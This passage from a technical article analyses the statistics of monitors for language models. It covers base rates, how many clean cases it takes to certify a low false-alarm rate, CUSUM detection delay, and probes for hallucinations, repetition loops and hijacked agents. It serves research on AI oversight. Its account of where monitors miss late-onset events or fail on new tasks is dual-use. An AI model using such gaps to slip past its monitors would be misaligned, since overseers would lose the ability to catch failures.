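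An operator can also check only the moments that matter most, such as requests to transfer money, where a larger share of cases are harmful. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this and gives an example with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate. The share of interventions that are justified rises from 8.3% when one interaction in 1,000 is an attack to 47.6% when one in 100 is.

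Published test results can hide this problem, because attacks are far more common in test sets than in real traffic. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents, which are tool-using models that have started to follow an attacker's planted instructions. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They then tested their own detectors, which read records of tool calls rather than activations. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless session 87.9% of the time. With attacks in 2% of sessions, it produced 12.2 false alarms for each true one.

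That figure implies a detection rate about four times the false-positive rate. On a test set in which half the sessions are attacks, 80% of the same detector's alarms would be true. With one attack in 100,000 sessions, it would raise about 25,000 false alarms for each true one. Its AUROC would be the same in all three cases, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are. Abbasi and colleagues also found that the proportion of alarms that were true varied between 3.9% and 11.7% when they changed only the share of harmless sessions that resemble attacks.

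### How many clean cases a low rate takes

Someone who claims a false-positive rate of 0.0009% has to demonstrate it on harmless cases. Suppose the monitor raises no false alarm in n independent cases. If its true rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

which falls below 5% once pn exceeds ln 20 ≈ 3. With 95% confidence, the test therefore shows only that p is below about 3/n. A monitor that passes 1,000 clean cases without an alarm could still have a false-positive rate of 0.3%, enough for 30,000 false alarms in 10 million exchanges. To certify 0.0009%, the tester needs

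n ≈ 3 / 0.000009 ≈ 330,000 clean cases without a single false alarm

A monitor that only just meets the requirement would almost always fail this test. One with half the permitted rate would pass only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it would pass 74% of the time. A longer test can allow a few false alarms. If it allows one, the bound is about 4.7/n and the tester needs about 530,000 cases.

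Harmless cases are plentiful. An operator can run the monitor on 330,000 real exchanges and have people check only the alarms, about three of which might come from harmful exchanges. Harmful cases are scarcer, and the same arithmetic applies. If a monitor catches 90 out of 100, its true detection rate is between about 83% and 94%, provided that the 100 resemble real attacks.

The cases also have to be independent. Ten versions of one prompt don't count as ten cases, because a monitor that misreads one will probably misread the others. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, ran into this problem with a web-browsing agent. The agent's recordings came from only 23 independent harmless task templates, but certifying a false-positive rate of 10% requires 29, and certifying 5% requires 59. Although the probe had an AUROC of 0.874, Gao could not justify any alarm threshold, and the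 test ended without one.

### Adding up evidence over several tokens

A monitor that reads every token can wait for more evidence before it decides. The standard method is CUSUM (for cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954. For each token it computes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and adds it to a running total that can't fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ)))

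Here xₜ is the reading at token t. The alarm comes when S reaches a threshold b. Suppose the four levels from before now describe readings at single tokens. "Low" then contributes −2.1, "medium" 0.3, "high" 2.0 and "very high" 3.7. With b = 5 and an event that begins at token 4, a run might look like this:

| Token | Reading | Evidence | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | −2.1 | 0 |
| 2 | High | +2.0 | 2.0 |
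| 3 | Low | −2.1 | 0 |
| 4 (event begins) | High | +2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | Medium | +0.3 | 2.3 |
| 6 | High | +2.0 | 4.3 |
| 7 | High | +2.0 | 6.3, alarm |

The stray "high" at token 2 has no lasting effect, and the delay is three tokens. Without the floor at zero, a long harmless opening would push the total far below zero, and the total would have to climb all the way back before the monitor could raise an alarm.

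A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer delay. Let γ be the average number of harmless tokens between false alarms. On harmless tokens the likelihood ratio averages

Σ p₀ · (p₁ / p₀) = Σ p₁ = 1

and so does the product of the ratios over any run of independent tokens. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 reaches e^b with probability at most e^(−b), so false alarms from any one starting point are exponentially rare. A threshold of b = ln γ is enough to keep them at least γ tokens apart on average. Once the event has begun, the total rises on average by

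D = Σ p₁ ln(p₁ / p₀)

per token, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures evidence in nats, units of about 1.44 bits. The total therefore reaches the threshold after roughly ln γ / D tokens.

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no other rule can do much better. For large γ,

worst-case delay ≥ about ln(γ) / D

where the worst case is the average delay for the least favourable starting point and the least favourable readings before it. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the same criterion for a different purpose, to decide when a model has reasoned long enough and can stop. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, note that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion if readings are independent and both distributions are known.

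With γ = 100,000 and 1 nat of evidence per token, the bound is ln 100,000 ≈ 11.5 tokens, though the formula is approximate and can be off by a token or so here. Doubling γ adds only 0.7 tokens, while halving the evidence per token doubles the delay. For normally distributed readings, 1 nat corresponds to a shift of 1.4 standard deviations, and a monitor with the same γ that tested each token separately, instead of accumulating evidence, would take about 460 tokens on average to react.

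Ten million answers of 500 tokens contain 5 billion tokens, so a limit of 90 false alarms allows one per 56 million tokens on average (γ ≈ 56 million). The bound is then 17.8 tokens, about six more than for γ = 100,000. A false-positive rate that is nearly unattainable for a single reading therefore seems to require only a few extra tokens, as long as the rare event lasts that long and each token adds new evidence.

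### Dependent tokens and short answers

Neighbouring activations come from almost the same text, so their errors tend to be correlated. In the extreme case where every reading appears ten times in a row, ten tokens carry as much evidence as one, and a delay of 11.5 tokens becomes 115. A CUSUM that counts each repeat as new evidence also raises many more false alarms, because one misleading "high" then adds 20 to the total instead of 2.

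The correct sum uses the probability of each reading given all earlier ones, and D becomes the average new evidence per token. Nobody knows these conditional probabilities for a language model's activations. An operator can instead set the threshold by running the monitor on harmless recordings, which restores control of the false-alarm rate but lengthens the delay.

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues for the conditional approach on a larger scale, where each observation is a whole interaction with a deployed system. Users adapt to earlier answers and companies update models, so past cases stop being representative. After such a change, old calibration guarantees may have to be suspended and rebuilt. The guarantees in this section also no longer hold if training changes the model's states in response to the monitor.

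Answers also end. A CUSUM with γ = 100,000 has about a 0.5% chance of raising a false alarm somewhere in a harmless 500-token answer, and over an endless text it would certainly raise one. Huang and Veeravalli therefore limit the probability δ of any false alarm within T tokens. They measure delay by the number of tokens that it exceeds only with some small probability. For large T, this number is at least about

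(ln T + ln(1/δ)) / K

where K is the logarithm of the average likelihood ratio once the event has begun. With T = 500 and δ = 0.0009%, the numerator is 6.2 + 11.6 = 17.8, the same as in the rare-event calculation. But K is never smaller than D, and for normal readings with a shifted average it is twice as large, which lowers the proved floor to about 9 tokens. Like Lorden's, this result assumes independent readings.

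No bound on detection delay helps when an event begins just before the answer ends. If a monitor needs 18 tokens to detect an event, and events begin at random points in a 500-token answer, about 3.6% of them begin too late for the monitor to raise an alarm before the answer is complete.

### Invented claims, token by token

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* applies this theory to invented claims, but its detectors read 33 numbers per token rather than activations. These numbers come from statistics of the text, tests of whether one passage follows from another, and the probabilities the writing model gave its own tokens. The test data were 2,700 answers, 943 of which contained at least one invented passage.

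| Detector | Average delay for the onsets it caught | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, each token separately | 31 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear, each token separately | 18 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, fixed threshold | 13 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |
| Lorden's bound | 1.3 tokens | |

The learned detector, a recurrent network, missed 70–76% of the onsets. If the delay for each miss is counted as the number of tokens left in the answer, the average delay is 56–66 tokens. That average also treats an alarm before the onset as a miss. Such early alarms must have been common, because the 1% false-alarm rate is per token and a typical faithful answer has about 125 tokens. To raise a false alarm in only 1% of such answers, a detector would need a per-token rate about a hundred times lower.

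Invented passages in this collection last about 11 tokens on average, so even when the best detector catches one, the alarm tends to come around when the passage ends. Lorden's theorem, however, assumes that the new state continues indefinitely.

Most of the gain over the linear detector came from replacing the linear score with a nonlinear one, which cut the delay by about 13 tokens. Adding up the evidence cut it by another 4.5. The last 2 tokens came from the network's memory of earlier text, but that gain was within the margin of error.

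The floor of 1.3 tokens is ln 100 divided by an estimated 3.5 nats per token. That estimate treats the 33 features as independent and normally distributed. Another estimator gives 2.8 nats and a floor of 1.6 tokens, so the choice of estimator makes little difference. Dependence between tokens could matter more. The network's scores at consecutive tokens have a correlation of 0.94, and the standard correction for such dependence predicts a delay of 126 tokens, more than ten times the observed delay. Neither formula fits the observed delay well, partly because both assume a large γ and 100 isn't large.

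The floor also applies only to these 33 features. A monitor that reads activations uses different evidence, so its floor could be higher or lower.

### Alarms before the failure

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) ran a direct test on activations. They chose a failure with a clear beginning, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches the length limit. They trained linear probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to raise an alarm from 256 tokens before the loop starts. They set the threshold to allow alarms in 5% of healthy answers.

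| Model | AUROC | First alarm before the loop | Same, for random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral-7B | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The three probes have almost the same AUROC, but the one for Mistral usually reacts only after the loop has begun. The AUROC here uses the highest score anywhere in the answer, so a late alarm counts as much as an early one. A rule that only checks whether an answer has reached the length limit has an AUROC of at least 0.998 on all three models, but it can never give a warning before the loop starts.

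The warnings for Apertus and Llama are better evidence that activations can show trouble before it appears in the text, because no simple rule based on repetition or the model's confidence warned much more often than random alarms. But the probes may be partly detecting length, since loops in these two models usually begin after a healthy answer would have ended. The warnings also depended on the kind of prompt. On prompts from sources not used in training, Llama's probe still detected almost every loop but gave advance warning in only 20% of cases.

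### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

Gao tested how a probe with a high AUROC performs at a fixed threshold. Gao set each threshold using separate harmless cases, aiming to keep the false alarm rate below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence.

| Task | AUROC | Detected at the 5% limit | Detected at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise high-stakes prompts | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Predict that the model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
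| Predict that an agent will obey planted instructions | 0.922 | 0 of 38 cases | 4 of 38 cases |

In the first two rows, the monitor combines activations with features of the text. Its detection rates are low partly because the thresholds were cautious. At the 5% limit, the actual false-positive rate on high-stakes prompts was 0.7%. Activations raised detection there to 64%, from 38% for a monitor that used only simple features of the text.

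The third row is the most worrying for anyone who wants to monitor agents. The agent attempted each task ten times, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the whole case. If the attempts are independent, a 5% chance of a false alarm on each attempt means about a 40% chance of at least one in the case.

The AUROC of 0.922 is for single attempts and doesn't reflect this. The probe in the table averages activations over the whole request. The study's main probe, which reads only the last token, detected 2 of the 38 positive cases at the 5% limit and 20 at the 10% limit. But its actual false-positive rate at the 10% limit was 19%, which would be very unlikely if the test cases resembled the ones used to set the threshold. Results from 38 positive cases and one 7-billion-parameter model aren't enough to establish a reliable detection rate for agents in general, but they do show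 that a correctly calculated threshold can fail on new tasks.

Training a probe for low false-positive rates might help. When Gao tried this for refusals, AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. Training a version for the 5% limit made detection worse.

Faulty tool calls are much more common than attacks, so base rates are less of a problem. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recognise faulty calls from the activation at the last token of the call, before the tool runs. Many of the errors were plausible but wrong values, which ordinary software checks don't catch. In models with 70 billion parameters, a threshold that detected 90% of the faulty calls also flagged about 34% of the correct ones, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across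 models and layers. At the same detection rate, the probes flagged 50–60% of correct calls in models with about 8 billion parameters.

The larger models got 9–15% of their calls wrong, so between a fifth and a third of the alarms would be true. That may be good enough if an alarm only makes the model check its call again. Each probe's test set contained only about 20 to 34 faulty calls, so the threshold for 90% detection is very uncertain. The 56-point gap between the detection and false-alarm rates shows that the total variation distance between the two groups of activations is at least about 0.56, but a better decoder might find a larger gap, so these results don't give the limit for such readings.

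A probe should also be compared with signals that need no extra computation. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 500 trivia questions and predicted which answers were wrong, using either a probe or output confidence, the probability that the model gave its own answer. Confidence did better in the five larger models, which have 410 million to 7 billion parameters. The biggest gap was for Pythia-6.9B, where the AUROC was 0.76 for confidence and 0.66 for the probe. (The gap is 0.157 in the paper's abstract but 0.101 in its table.) The comparison slightly favoured the probes, since each was scored at its best layer and position.

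The probe's advantage is that it can be read before the model begins to answer, when output confidence isn't yet available. But before the first token, the probes for the five larger models had AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. None of the seven models has more than 7 billion parameters, and in the tool-call tests larger models were easier to read.
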